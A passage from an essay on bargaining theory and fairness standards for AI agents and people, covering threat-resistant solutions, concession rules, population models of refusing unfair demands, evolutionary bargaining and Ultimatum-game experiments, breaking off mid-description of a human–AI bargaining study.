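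Programs that had trained separately typically cooperated in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and in a similar game about collecting coins. In the repeated concert game and an unequal version of the coin game, they did slightly worse than programs that had trained together if both pursued the same measure of welfare, and much worse if they pursued different ones. Any outcome that was best by one of the measures in use received the maximum score, so the low scores reflect wasted payoffs, not just unequal ones. In the unequal coin game, some programs also punished a partner for trying to follow a different impartial standard, which they treated as cheating.

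The welfare-maximising programs unsurprisingly clashed, since the experimenters had given them different standards. The results from the other method are more informative because those programs were given no standard. Separate training runs of the concert game settled on different efficient outcomes, and programs from different runs then failed to coordinate. However, these games were very simple, and the programs knew each other's payoffs. Real negotiators often don't know each other's payoffs and may disagree about the facts as well as about fairness.

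### A standard that resists threats

One response is to look for a better standard of fairness, which everyone would have good reason to adopt. The LessWrong writer Diffractor proposed the ROSE value as an attempt at one. It addresses a weakness of both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which let an agent increase its share by finding ways to make disagreement worse for the other side.

Suppose A acquires a weapon that would lower B's payoff by 100 if they failed to agree, and that A could use without any loss to itself. B now gains more than 100 from almost any deal, and the Nash solution moves from (5, 10) to (10, 0), so A gets the whole machine. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (6.67, 6.67) to about (9.23, 1.54). Agents who bargain by either standard therefore give one another a reason to build weapons.

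ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". For two agents, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Convert both payoffs into an imaginary currency, using the rate at which one side's gain costs the other at the solution itself. In the machine example, one unit for A costs B two units, so A's payoffs count double and the whole machine is worth 20.
2. Suppose that A has the initiative. It takes the most it can get without leaving B worse off than disagreement would, and B gets whatever remains of the 20. A takes a payoff of 10, which is worth the full 20, and B gets 0.
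3. Suppose instead that B has the initiative. It takes 10, and A gets the remaining 10, which is a payoff of 5 to A.
4. Average the two results. A gets 7.5 and B gets 5.

A's weapon does not change this answer, because it does not change the most either agent could get from the machine. The disagreement outcome matters only if it limits what one side can demand before the other walks away.

Some threats still work, such as when A can arrange things so that every option hurts B except the ones A likes. Diffractor found that these threats can raise A's share, but roughly in line with what A stands to gain, not with how much harm A could do. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions, and the two sides can then disagree about which one to use. Diffractor suggested that they bargain again over those solutions, and expected each round to leave less in dispute, but had not proved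 that this would work.

In the machine example, ROSE also adds a third split to the two already in dispute. If A insists on its ROSE share and B on its Nash share, they need 25 hours instead of 23.33. A new standard prevents conflict only if both sides adopt it. In a footnote to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni writes that he is not especially excited about finding more attractive symmetric solutions and would rather see work on why an agent might refuse every symmetric bargain.

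### Conceding without rewarding the other side

Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal lets agents keep their different standards and still avoid the worst outcome. In the four-round Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, you regard the (12, 12) from constant cooperation as fair and would refuse (9, 14), even if the alternative is the (8, 8) from constant defection. (Your payoff comes first.)

Suppose the other player honestly thinks that (12, 12) favours you and that (11, 13) would be fair. (The 13 is only illustrative, since the most the other player could get in this game while you get 11 is 12.67.) If you accept (11, 13), players gain by adopting ideas of fairness that favour themselves. If you both refuse to move, you both get 8.

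You can still safely accept (10, 11) because it leaves the other player with less than 12. The other player can safely accept it too, since you get less than the 11 it considers fair for you. You both do better than under constant defection, even though you both think the deal is unfair.

To find a deal, each agent lists outcomes, starting at its own fair point. Each step down the list is worse for that agent and at least slightly worse for the other. Yudkowsky's example begins (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Unless one agent has a very skewed idea of fairness, the two lists should meet somewhere. If they don't, both agents fall back on constant defection. An agent may stop its list early if the outcomes become too lopsided.

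In the machine example, A's list starts at (6.67, 6.67) and B's at (5, 10). Suppose each agent takes k off the other's payoff for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of its fair point. A accepts an outcome (x, y), in which A gets x and B gets y, if y is no more than 6.67 − k(6.67 − x). B accepts it if x is no more than 5 − k(10 − y). With k at 0.5, as in Yudkowsky's list, the best outcome that both accept is about (2.22, 4.44). With k at 0.1, it is about (4.65, 6.46).

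Neither agent can gain by exaggerating. Suppose k is 0.1 and A claims that the fair outcome is (8, 4). The lists then meet at about (4.36, 3.64), so A's payoff falls by 0.28 and B's falls by 2.82, about ten times as much.

A would have done best in this encounter by accepting B's standard, which would have given it 5. Yudkowsky argues that A should not do so, because an agent with a looser idea of fairness does worse on average against opponents who might exploit it. An agent therefore gives up a little in each honest disagreement to protect itself from dishonest ones, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of each it expects.

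### Giving each side what the other thinks fair

Stuart Armstrong suggested a simpler arrangement in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Each side gets the payoff that the other side considers fair for it. B thinks 5 is fair for A, and A thinks 6.67 is fair for B, so the outcome is (5, 6.67). This is the limit of Yudkowsky's procedure as k shrinks to 0. The two agents leave 3.33 hours of machine time unused.

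The same disagreement can also play out by probabilistic refusal. If B offers (5, 10), A's acceptance rule from the Ultimatum game tells it to accept just under two-thirds of the time. If A offers (6.67, 6.67), B accepts just under three-quarters of the time. The expected payoffs compare as follows, with slight rounding for the margins:

| How they handle the disagreement | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
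| Both insist on their fair points | 0 | 0 |
| B offers (5, 10) and A accepts at random | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| A offers (6.67, 6.67) and B accepts at random | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Lists with k = 0.5 | 2.22 | 4.44 |
| Lists with k = 0.1 | 4.65 | 6.46 |
| Armstrong's arrangement | 5.00 | 6.67 |

Armstrong's arrangement gives A 1.67 more than A's random refusals do, and gives B the same. It replaces a one-third chance of losing everything with a certain but smaller loss. This works only if the agents can waste part of the gain, for example by leaving the machine idle. A responder in the Ultimatum game cannot do this.

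The drawback is that neither side's claim affects its own payoff. A gets 5 whatever it says is fair, but if it claims (8, 4), B's payoff falls from 6.67 to 4. A side that breaks ties in the most damaging way, called a "pirate", would therefore exaggerate. A commenter pointed out that A could also use its claim as a threat, by offering to name an outcome better for B in return for a favour. Armstrong agreed. He had said at the start that the unused gains leave room for further negotiation, where blackmail is possible. He thought every system had this weakness, even one in which a lottery decides who dictates the outcome, because each side can promise to be a kinder dictator if the other promises the same.

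Yudkowsky's penalty removes the indifference, but it also leaves honest agents worse off every time they disagree about what is fair. A commenter worked out that if both agents choose their lists to serve their own interests, each prefers the smallest penalty that still deters exploitation, so the result comes arbitrarily close to Armstrong's. Another commenter thought that an agent known to ignore blackmail would need no penalty at all. A larger penalty makes sense when spite, mistakes or poor communication are possible, so an agent that cannot rule these out should accept some extra waste.

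### Fair sets

In *Cooperative Oracles*, Scott Garrabrant generalized the procedure to any number of players. Each player has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which it does not feel exploited and may include outcomes in which it exploits others. The players find the outcomes in everyone's fair set and choose one that is Pareto-efficient among them, picking arbitrarily if there are several.

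The method needs a guarantee that the fair sets overlap. Garrabrant required that each player has a response that leaves it unexploited, whatever the other players do, and that these responses do not jump as the others change their behaviour. If the set of responses also meets a technical condition on its shape, a standard fixed-point theorem shows that at least one outcome belongs to every fair set. An efficient one can be found by taking the shared outcomes that are best for the first player, then keeping those that are best for the second, and so on.

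His examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player chooses how often to cooperate. If both always cooperate, each gets a payoff of 1. If each player objects only when the other gets more, they both accept an outcome only if they cooperate equally often. The best such outcome is for both to always cooperate.

In his next example, each player believes it should cooperate 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other player 0.8. With the penalty of 0.1 per unit described earlier, the best outcome that both accept gives each about 0.77, compared with 0.8 under Armstrong's arrangement. Each player wanted 0.1 more than an equal share, but because they disagree, each gets about 0.23 less than that share.

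Fair sets do not protect an agent that defines its set carelessly. In the last example, one player considers any outcome fair if it has itself cooperated. The other player objects only to getting less than the first. Every outcome in which the first player cooperates is therefore acceptable to both, including one in which the second always defects. All these outcomes are efficient, and the method provides no way to choose among them.

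### Why an agent might refuse to take part

All of these procedures depend on both sides agreeing to use them. DiGiovanni accepts that if both sides agree, they avoid conflict and neither gains by demanding more, but he doubts that both will always want to agree. In his example, "Friendly" is an AI that shares human goals and "Clippy" is one that does not. Clippy is very confident that Friendly will back down if they have no such procedure, and does not regard conflict as especially bad.

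An invented example shows why Clippy might refuse. The two AIs are dividing a pie of 10. Friendly can demand 3 or 5, and Clippy can demand 5 or 7. If they demand more than 10 in total, they fight, and Friendly loses 20 while Clippy gets 0. The procedure would replace the fight with a deal that gives Friendly 2 and Clippy 4. Friendly thinks Clippy is equally likely to demand 5 or 7.

Without the procedure, Friendly expects −7.5 from demanding 5 and is sure of getting 3 if it demands 3. It therefore demands 3, and Clippy can take 7. With the procedure, Friendly expects 3.5 from demanding 5, so that becomes the better choice, and Clippy ends up with 4 if it demands 7. Clippy opts out of the procedure because making conflict less dangerous would encourage Friendly to demand 5.

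Clippy takes a risk by opting out, because Friendly might demand 5 even without the procedure. Clippy should expect to gain only if it thinks the chance of this is below about 43 per cent. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy should not be so confident, but he points out that this needs a separate argument, which a procedure for settling disputes does not provide.

Friendly could try to remove the problem by committing to demand no more if Clippy takes part than it would have demanded otherwise. If Friendly would have demanded 3, Clippy still gets 7. If Friendly would have demanded 5, Clippy gets 4 instead of 0. Taking part can then only help Clippy. With this commitment, the procedure becomes a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves all sides at least as well off whatever their original strategies were.

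Clippy has to believe Friendly's commitment, and this may be harder to achieve than with most commitments. An agent that promises to accept 5 can show the part of its code that accepts 5. Friendly has promised to match the demand it would have made if Clippy had opted out, but Clippy has not opted out. To check the promise, Clippy would have to work out how Friendly would have behaved if it had believed something else, after a period in which other information might have influenced its decision.

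If Clippy opts out, Friendly may also infer that Clippy expects to win a fight, and might then demand less. If Clippy takes part, it may seem easier to push, so Friendly could have reason to demand more even if it gave no thought to the softer fallback. DiGiovanni says that the repair depends on non-trivial assumptions about how Friendly interprets Clippy's decision. He adds that AIs may face high-stakes bargains before they are very good at bargaining, and that it may take time to make such commitments believable.

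### Whether to change one's standard after a refusal

An agent whose offers keep failing might conclude that its idea of fairness is wrong. The children who divide jellychips in *planecrash* are expected to keep playing until they come to agree on what is fair and refuse fewer offers. An agent that never changes its mind may lose a great deal over time, especially in complicated negotiations, where two honest standards can differ widely.

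However, an agent that gives up its standard whenever others refuse it is easy to exploit. If A responds to B's refusals by adopting the Nash solution, they reach (5, 10). This is no worse for A than Armstrong's arrangement and better than refusing at random, but B gets 3.33 more than it would have under either. Anyone who learns how A behaves therefore has a reason to refuse A's standard too.

Stastny and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off. They gave their welfare-maximising program a set of acceptable standards instead of one. If its partner is following another standard in the set, the program picks again at random from the set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. This greatly improved cooperation between separately trained programs. In the concert game, they failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common. But when a program that accepted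 two standards met a partner that accepted only one of them, it always ended up following the partner's standard. The researchers concluded that flexible programs are less likely to fail through disagreement but easier to exploit.

Participants in the 2013 discussion disagreed about how serious this is. One argued that agents who adjust their idea of fairness to match others' are trivially exploitable. Another replied that it depends on how they adjust, since an agent can change its standard in some circumstances without giving way to everyone who wants it to. Yudkowsky advised that an agent should not tailor its list of concessions to the other side in a way that rewards skewed claims.

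It therefore matters why an agent changes its mind. If B shows that it has 10 hours of work, or that a task takes more effort than A had realised, A has learned something relevant under any standard of fairness. A learns very little from a refusal alone, because B would refuse whether it sincerely favoured the Nash solution or had chosen it for the extra 3.33. A could learn more by checking whether B keeps to the Nash solution in bargains where it gives B less.

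The two sides might also agree to split the difference by tossing a coin between (5, 10) and (6.67, 6.67). This would give them (5.83, 8.33) on average, which wastes nothing and is better for both than Armstrong's arrangement. But if A had claimed from the start that (8, 4) was fair, a coin toss between that and (5, 10) would have given it 6.5 on average, so agents who know they will split the difference have a reason to exaggerate what they think is fair.

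## How many agents must adopt the policy

An agent often has to choose a bargaining policy before it knows whom it will meet, and some of the agents it meets may follow other policies. Whether an unfair demand is profitable then depends on how common each kind of agent is. DiGiovanni's first condition was that virtually all capable agents adopt the fair-demand policy. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains in a footnote that the condition does not say literally all because solving every bargaining problem would be too high a bar. Far fewer agents must adopt the policy to make unfair demands unprofitable than to prevent conflict.

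### A population with three kinds of agent

Suppose that agents from a large population meet in random pairs to divide 10 dollars, and that nobody can tell in advance what kind of agent the other is. The population contains three kinds:

- A share f are fair-demand agents, who ask for 5 dollars and at first refuse every unfair demand.
- A share c are compliant agents. They also ask for 5 dollars, but they accept less if the other side insists.
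- A share g are rigid demanders, who have committed themselves unconditionally to some demand d between 5 and 10 dollars.

This is what the agent in each row earns from the agent in each column:

| | Fair-demand | Compliant | Rigid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fair-demand** | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Compliant** | 5 | 5 | 10 − d |
| **Rigid** | 0 | d | 0 |

On average, a fair-demand agent earns 5f + 5c and a rigid demander earns dc. Demanding d therefore pays only if

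(d − 5)c > 5f.

A rigid demander that asks for d dollars gains d − 5 dollars whenever it meets a compliant agent and loses 5 dollars whenever it meets a fair one. If it demands 6, it gains only 1 dollar from each compliant agent, so compliant agents must outnumber fair ones by more than five to one for the demand to be profitable. If it demands 9, the ratio only has to exceed 1.25 to one, and as the demand approaches 10, the required ratio approaches one to one. Strict refusal therefore makes every unfair demand unprofitable as long as fair-demand agents are at least as common as compliant ones. If there are no rigid demanders yet, this means fair-demand agents must make up at least half the population.

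### The effect of refusing less often

The probabilistic rule wastes less, but it needs more help from the rest of the population. Suppose fair-demand agents accept a demand for 6 dollars exactly 5/6 of the time. A rigid demander now expects 5 dollars from them, the same as if it had asked for a fair share. It averages 5f + 6c, while a fair-demand agent averages 5f + 5c + 3.33g, because it sometimes accepts 4 dollars from a rigid demander. Demanding 6 pays whenever

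c > 3.33g.

The condition no longer depends on the number of fair-demand agents. If 95 per cent of the population follow the policy, 4 per cent are compliant and 1 per cent are rigid, the rigid agents earn more than the fair-demand agents. Only the risk of meeting each other still discourages rigid demanders, and that risk is small when they are rare. If they all demand 9 dollars, they do better than fair-demand agents whenever the compliant share, c, is more than about 0.14 times the rigid share, g.

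Fair-demand agents can restore the deterrent by refusing more often. Suppose rigid demanders are so rare that we can ignore meetings with them, and let p be the probability that a fair-demand agent accepts a demand for 6. Demanding 6 does not pay if 6pf + 6c is at most 5f + 5c, which means that

p ≤ 5/6 − c/(6f).

The extra refusal needed is therefore at least c/(6f). If 90 per cent of agents are fair and 10 per cent compliant, fair-demand agents can accept a demand for 6 at most 81.5 per cent of the time, down from 83.3 per cent. For a demand of 9, the limit falls from 55.6 to 50.6 per cent. The limit for a demand of 6 reaches 0 when compliant agents outnumber fair ones by five to one, which is the threshold for strict refusal.

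Yudkowsky made a similar point in the discussion below *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. He imagined a population in which most agents hold to one fair point but a few accept a worse one. If skewing your own fair point doesn't lower your payoff with the majority, even one exploitable agent gives everyone a reason to do it. When two agents with skewed fair points meet, they destroy a great deal of value. He concluded that the other side's payoff must fall at a slope "steep enough" that the few exploitable agents aren't worth pursuing.

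In the model, "steep enough" means that a demander's expected payoff from each fair-demand agent is at least (d − 5)c/f below 5 dollars. Yudkowsky's suggestion, raising the acceptance probability to the power 1.01, achieves this for every possible demand only if there are at least 145 fair-demand agents for each compliant one. *Cooperative Oracles* uses a larger margin, under which the demander loses 0.1 for every unit the refuser loses, and this works with ten fair-demand agents for each compliant one. A margin that looks adequate against a single well-informed opponent can therefore be much too small for a mixed population.

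### Fewer clashes or stronger deterrence

Now suppose that 80 per cent of agents are fair-demand, 10 per cent are compliant and 10 per cent are rigid. A fair-demand agent meets a rigid one in 16 per cent of pairs, and two rigid agents meet in another 1 per cent. Under strict refusal, all of these pairs clash, or 17 per cent of the total. If rigid agents demand 6 and fair-demand agents refuse only one time in six, the share that clash falls to about 3.7 per cent.

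| | Strict refusal, d = 6 | Probabilistic refusal, d = 6 | Strict refusal, d = 9 | Probabilistic refusal, d = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that clash | 17% | 3.7% | 17% | 8.1% |
| Fair-demand agents earn | 4.50 | 4.83 | 4.50 | 4.56 |
| Compliant agents earn | 4.90 | 4.90 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Rigid demanders earn | 0.60 | 4.60 | 0.90 | 4.90 |

Strict refusal leaves a rigid demander with less than a dollar on average, so an agent that could choose its policy would be unlikely to choose being rigid. Probabilistic refusal prevents most of the clashes when the demand is 6 dollars, but being rigid then costs the demander only 23 cents. When the demand is 9 dollars, being rigid is the most profitable of the three policies. The rule still guarantees that a rigid demander gets no more than 5 dollars on average from a fair-demand agent, but the demander makes its profit from the compliant agents.

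DiGiovanni said in the discussion of his post that insisting strictly on fairness with everyone is risky if some agents may already have committed to high demands. The table supports this for agents who cannot change, against whom strict refusal does worse than probabilistic refusal. However, strict refusal does discourage other agents from becoming rigid.

### Who pays for the refusals

In every column of the table, compliant agents earn more than fair-demand agents. The two kinds do equally well against everyone except rigid demanders. Against a rigid demander, a compliant agent always gets 10 − d, while a fair-demand agent gets that amount only when it accepts. The difference in average earnings is (1 − p)(10 − d)g, which is never negative.

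Refusing unfair demands is a public good, because each refusal costs the refuser money but helps deter unfair demands against everyone, including agents who never refuse. In a large population, one agent's refusals hardly change which demands are profitable for others, so an agent that cares only about its own earnings would rather let others refuse.

This problem remains even when deterrence succeeds. If there are no rigid demanders, nobody has to refuse a demand, and fair-demand and compliant agents earn the same, so nothing stops compliant agents from becoming more common by chance or carelessness. Once compliant agents pass the threshold, rigid demanders can profit, and from then on compliant agents earn more than fair ones.

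If agents keep switching to whichever policy earns more, fair-demand agents can disappear. With a demand of 6, the population settles at 80 per cent compliant and 20 per cent rigid, where both kinds average 4.80 dollars and 4 per cent of pairs clash. With a demand of 9, it settles at 20 per cent compliant and 80 per cent rigid, where both kinds average 1.80 dollars and 64 per cent of pairs clash. A lone fair-demand agent would earn less than the others, so the policy could not return one agent at a time.

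### When agents can see each other's policies

These results assume that nobody can tell a fair-demand agent from a compliant one. If a demander can instead see the other agent's policy and adjust its demand, it will ask a compliant agent for 9 dollars and a strict fair-demand agent for 5. The fair-demand agent then gets 5 dollars and the compliant agent gets 1, so refusing unfair demands now benefits the agent that adopts the policy.

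*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) studies a population whose agents may recognise each other's strategies. "Obstinate" agents make the same demand of everyone, while "sophisticated" agents adapt to what they expect from their opponent. If the size of the pie is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split. But if conditions are noisy enough, sophisticated agents also survive. This makes partial adoption less secure, because rigid demanders can exploit agents that adapt to firm demands.

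Other models also suggest that visibility matters, but they differ on how much is needed. Torsell reviews several in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*. In Güth and Yaari's model of the Ultimatum game, agents with a taste for fairness can displace selfish ones, but only because players can see each other's type. Nowak and colleagues found that fair behaviour can evolve if proposers have information about what responders accepted in the past. In Huck and Oechssler's simplified version of the game, agents who punish low offers can survive even if players know only how common each type is. Kim and Lee studied a demand game with alternating offers and a pie of unknown size. They found that a dislike of inequality evolves when players know each other's type, but that uncertainty about types can undo this result.

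Visibility can also help rigid demanders, who may be unable to change their demand but able to choose their partners. An agent that demands 9 dollars averages more than 5 dollars if more than five in nine of its partners are compliant. Random pairing in a population that is 10 per cent compliant falls far short of that share, but an agent that can recognise and seek out compliant partners could reach it, however many fair-demand agents there are in the rest of the population.

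Rigid demanders then mostly leave fair-demand agents alone, and compliant agents lose out. This gives compliant agents a reason to start refusing, and if they do, rigid demanders run out of partners who will give in. However, this takes time, and it requires that agents can change their policy and that others notice the change.

### Whether fair division would evolve

A population might also arrive at fair demands without planning, if agents copy what has worked or if successful types multiply. The philosopher Brian Skyrms explored this in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), using the simple demand game, played for shares of a cake.

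Half is the only single demand that can take over a population and remain stable. If everyone demanded 60 per cent, they would all get nothing, and a newcomer who asked for a little under 40 per cent would do better. If everyone demanded 30 per cent, a newcomer who asked for slightly more would do better. If everyone demands half, a newcomer who asks for less gets less, and one who asks for more gets nothing.

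A population can also settle into a stable mixture of demands. Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, analysed a version with three types of player. Modest players demand a third of the cake, fair players demand half, and greedy players demand two-thirds. They meet at random, and types that earn more than average become more common in proportion to how well they do, a rule called the replicator dynamics. The two stable outcomes are a population of only fair players and one split evenly between greedy and modest players. In the mixed population, both types average a third of the cake, and a quarter of all pairs are two greedy players, who get nothing.

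The population's final mix of strategies depends on its initial mix. If more than 70 per cent of players are fair, they average at least 35 per cent of the cake, compared with 33 per cent for modest players and at most 20 per cent for greedy ones, so fair players take over. They can sometimes take over from a smaller initial share. A population that is one-sixth fair, one-third greedy and one-half modest is balanced between the two outcomes, and a small change in the mix can lead to either.

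Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, estimated how often each outcome occurs when players divide ten dimes. They started 100,000 simulated populations from random mixtures of demands:

| Final state | Runs out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4 and others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3 and others 7 | 8,801 |
| More unequal mixtures | 1,521 |

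Finer or coarser divisions of the money gave similar results, and between 57 and 63 per cent of populations settled on equal division. More than a third instead ended in a state where some pairs always clash. In the most common such state, two-thirds of players demand 4 and one-third demand 6, so about 11 per cent of pairs get nothing.

Occasional experiments or mistakes can move a population out of such a state. The economist Peyton Young showed in 1993 that as these chance changes become rarer, the long-run share of time the population spends at fair division approaches 100 per cent. Enough of them will eventually move the population out of any stable state, but fair division is the hardest to leave.

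Alexander and Skyrms objected that the long run in Young's result may take far too long to arrive. In a population of 10,000 that has settled on demands of 4 and 6, 1,334 of the players who demand 6 would have to try demanding 5 at once. If one player in a hundred experimented in each generation, only about 33 of the 3,333 players who demand 6 would experiment at a time. We can therefore infer little from Young's result about how agents that have only just begun to bargain will behave.

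### Who meets whom

Fair division does much better if players tend to meet their own type. Two fair players split the whole cake, two modest players waste a third of it, and two greedy players get nothing. Skyrms raised each type's chance of meeting itself from x, its share of the population, to x + 0.2(1 − x). This made the mixture of greedy and modest players unstable, and every population that contained any fair players ended up entirely fair.

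Players could sort themselves this way by living near each other. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where they bargained with their eight neighbours and then copied the most successful one if that neighbour had done better than they had. Fair division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after about 16 generations on average. It failed only in populations that began with fewer than 17 fair players. When the researchers kept the copying rule but matched players with random strangers in each generation, fair division took over in only about 68 per cent of runs, so the improvement came from dealing with neighbours.

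A group of fair players grows because those at its edge earn more than their neighbours who demand 6. A fair player just inside the edge has eight fair neighbours and earns 40 dimes, and one on the edge earns 35. A player just outside who demands 6 earns at most 30, because its three fair neighbours give it nothing and at most five others demand 4. The players outside therefore begin to copy the fair players. A player who demands 9 can earn 45 at the edge, so its neighbours copy it instead. But players who demand 9 earn nothing from each other, and the fair players soon regain the ground they lost.

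D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, questioned whether players would sort themselves like this if they could choose their partners. Fair players benefit from meeting each other, but greedy players have every reason to avoid their own kind, and modest players get their third whomever they meet. The critics built a simulation in which each type could have its own preferences:

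1. When all three types tended to meet their own kind, fair division won from almost every starting point, as Skyrms had found.
2. When only the fair players sought each other out, some populations again ended with a mixture of greedy and modest players.
3. When greedy players also avoided each other, the range of starting points that led to this mixture grew by about 67 per cent.
4. When choosing partners carried a cost, the range grew by about another 13 per cent, because modest players do not need to choose.

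According to Skyrms's formula, fair players who seek each other out can break up the mixture on their own only if their added tendency to do so is above one-third, and the value used here is 0.2. The greedy players in the third simulation resemble rigid demanders who pick their targets, so choosing partners can strengthen either fair or greedy players.

Skyrms replied that fair division, once established, remains stable under any process that favours the most successful type. He accepted that who meets whom is crucial, and that anyone who uses sorting to explain fairness needs independent evidence that it took place. He thought that the mixture of greedy and modest players would become unstable again if players got better at choosing partners, whereas D'Arms and colleagues had found that the mixture only became more likely.

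Learning during an agent's lifetime may help fairness too. In Torsell's own model, two agents play a demand game 50 times, and each chooses what seems best given what its partner has demanded so far. Selfish agents care only about their own share, while fair-minded agents also dislike unequal outcomes. In the main version, the demands are 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and the agents earn the following totals on average:

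| | Against a selfish agent | Against a fair-minded agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish agent earns** | 228 | 223 |
| **Fair-minded agent earns** | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded agents do better than selfish ones against either type, so they eventually take over from any starting mixture that includes them. They are slower to give in to a high demand, and two of them agree sooner than two selfish agents do. But even the selfish agents in this model adjust to what their partner does, so none is committed to a high demand.

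The simple demand game also leaves out the compliant agent, which caused much of the trouble in the population above. A compliant agent asks for half and gives way only under pressure, so it loses nothing in a population where everyone else is fair. The game's modest players ask for less than half even when they meet each other, so they always get less than an even split. These models therefore show how fair demands can spread, but not that agents will stay willing to refuse unfair ones.

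### What "near-universal" has to mean

If the aim is only to make unfair demands unprofitable, adoption need not be near-universal. With strict refusal and random pairing, fair-demand agents only need to be as common as compliant ones. With a moderate margin on the probabilistic rule, they need to outnumber compliant agents by about ten to one.

But unfair demands can be unprofitable even when most pairs clash. Suppose that 20 per cent of agents are fair and strictly refuse unfair demands, 10 per cent are compliant, and 70 per cent have already committed to demanding 6 dollars. The rigid demanders average 0.60 dollars and the fair agents average 1.50 dollars, so nobody has a reason to become rigid, but 77 per cent of pairs still clash.

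The policy prevents conflict only if very few agents are rigid demanders. To keep clashes to no more than one pair in a thousand, fewer than about one agent in 2,000 can be rigid, even if everyone else follows the policy strictly. With probabilistic refusal, the limit is about one in 335 if rigid agents demand 6, and about one in 890 if they demand 9. The risk also adds up over repeated bargains. At the 3.7 per cent clash rate in the earlier example, there is a 53 per cent chance of at least one clash in 20 independent bargains.

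Deterrence could gradually remove rigid demanders from a population in which agents copy success. But it does not stop an agent that has already committed to a demand, or one that misjudges how many others will give in. If 95 per cent of agents refuse unfair demands but a newcomer believes 60 per cent will give in, the newcomer will expect to profit from demanding 9. DiGiovanni worries about agents that commit to high demands because they expect many others to comply.

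A small number of stubborn agents also does not ensure that everyone else will settle on a fair division. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) models rational and stubborn players who first choose their demands and then decide when to concede. If stubborn players are unlikely, either type can receive any feasible payoff in equilibrium. If they are likely, the two sides either agree at once or face long delays.

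## How people and language models treat unfair demands

A bargainer gains from unfair demands only if enough others give in to them. Since 1982, economists have studied how people respond to such demands, mostly with the Ultimatum game. More recently, researchers have put language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the same positions. People refuse very unfair offers often enough to deter them, but usually accept slightly unfair ones. Language models from different developers mostly make compatible demands, though many do so by asking for less than half.

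### People in the Ultimatum game

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first Ultimatum experiments in 1982. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but many of their responders rejected positive offers. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40 per cent of the money and responders rejected 16 per cent of offers.

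In industrial societies the most common offer is half, according to Henrich (2000), and responders often reject offers below 20 per cent. The review *Social preferences across different populations* reports that most recipients reject offers of 20 per cent or less. Offers are sometimes lower in small-scale societies, but researchers have found no society that fits the standard prediction of offers close to nothing. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* found regional differences in how responders behaved, but not in how proposers did.

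Under the probabilistic rule, if half is fair, a fair-demand agent refuses a proposer who demands 80 per cent at least three times in eight. People refuse such demands more often. If more than half of them reject an offer of 20 per cent, the proposer expects less than 40 per cent of the pie and would have done better with an even split.

To deter a proposer from making the slightly unfair demand of 60 per cent, responders must refuse it at least one time in six, or 16.7 per cent of the time. The average rejection rate is 16 per cent, but this includes the lowest offers, which people reject most. They probably reject an offer of 40 per cent less often, in which case a proposer who makes one can expect slightly more than half the pie on average.

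In some experiments, responders state in advance the least they would accept. This is called the strategy method. It is a mild form of binding commitment, because responders cannot relent after seeing the offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that under this method responders were less willing to accept offers and proposers offered more. But proposers do not see this minimum before making their offer, so responders cannot use it to force better terms, as they could in a commitment race.

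### A taste for fairness or a policy of deterrence

A person may refuse a low offer to discourage others from making one, or because they dislike getting less than someone else. Someone who only dislikes unequal outcomes may accept the offer when the inequality is small or when refusing would mean giving up a lot.

Economists often describe such a dislike with a formula by Fehr and Schmidt, which *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) applies to language models. If a responder gets x and the proposer gets a larger amount y, the responder values the outcome at x − α(y − x), where α measures how much it minds being behind. With a pie of 10 dollars, y is 10 − x, and the responder does better by accepting whenever x is more than

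10α / (1 + 2α).

The threshold is 2.50 dollars if α is 0.5 and 4 dollars if α is 2. It stays below 5 dollars however large α becomes, so a proposer who knows the threshold can always keep more than half without being refused. For example, a proposer who knows that α is 0.5 can keep almost 7.50 dollars. A fair-demand agent would refuse that demand at least a third of the time.

Proposers who deal with strangers do not know anyone's threshold, so facing a mix of responders with different thresholds is like facing a fair-demand agent that decides at random whether to refuse. An even split is the most profitable offer if enough responders refuse each lower offer. A population can therefore deter unfair demands without any of its members trying to.

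Oosterbeek and colleagues found that people reject fewer offers when the pie is larger, and that proposers offer a smaller share. If this trend continues beyond the sums used in laboratories, people will be least willing to refuse when the stakes are highest. By contrast, neither the fair-demand rule nor the Fehr and Schmidt formula makes refusals depend on the size of the pie.

### Refusing an opponent that will not remember

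In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) report an experiment at the University of Osaka in which people had very little to gain from deterrence. The 78 participants divided 100 points in each of ten rounds. Each point was worth 40 yen, and one round was chosen at random for payment. A third of the participants bargained with each other and changed partners every round. The others bargained with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which kept no memory from one round to the next.

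Each round had up to three stages:

1. The first player made an offer.
2. If the second player refused, it made a counteroffer.
3. If the first player refused that, it made a last offer. If the second player refused again, both got nothing.

The first player's points lost 40 per cent of their value with each new stage, and the second player's lost 60 per cent.

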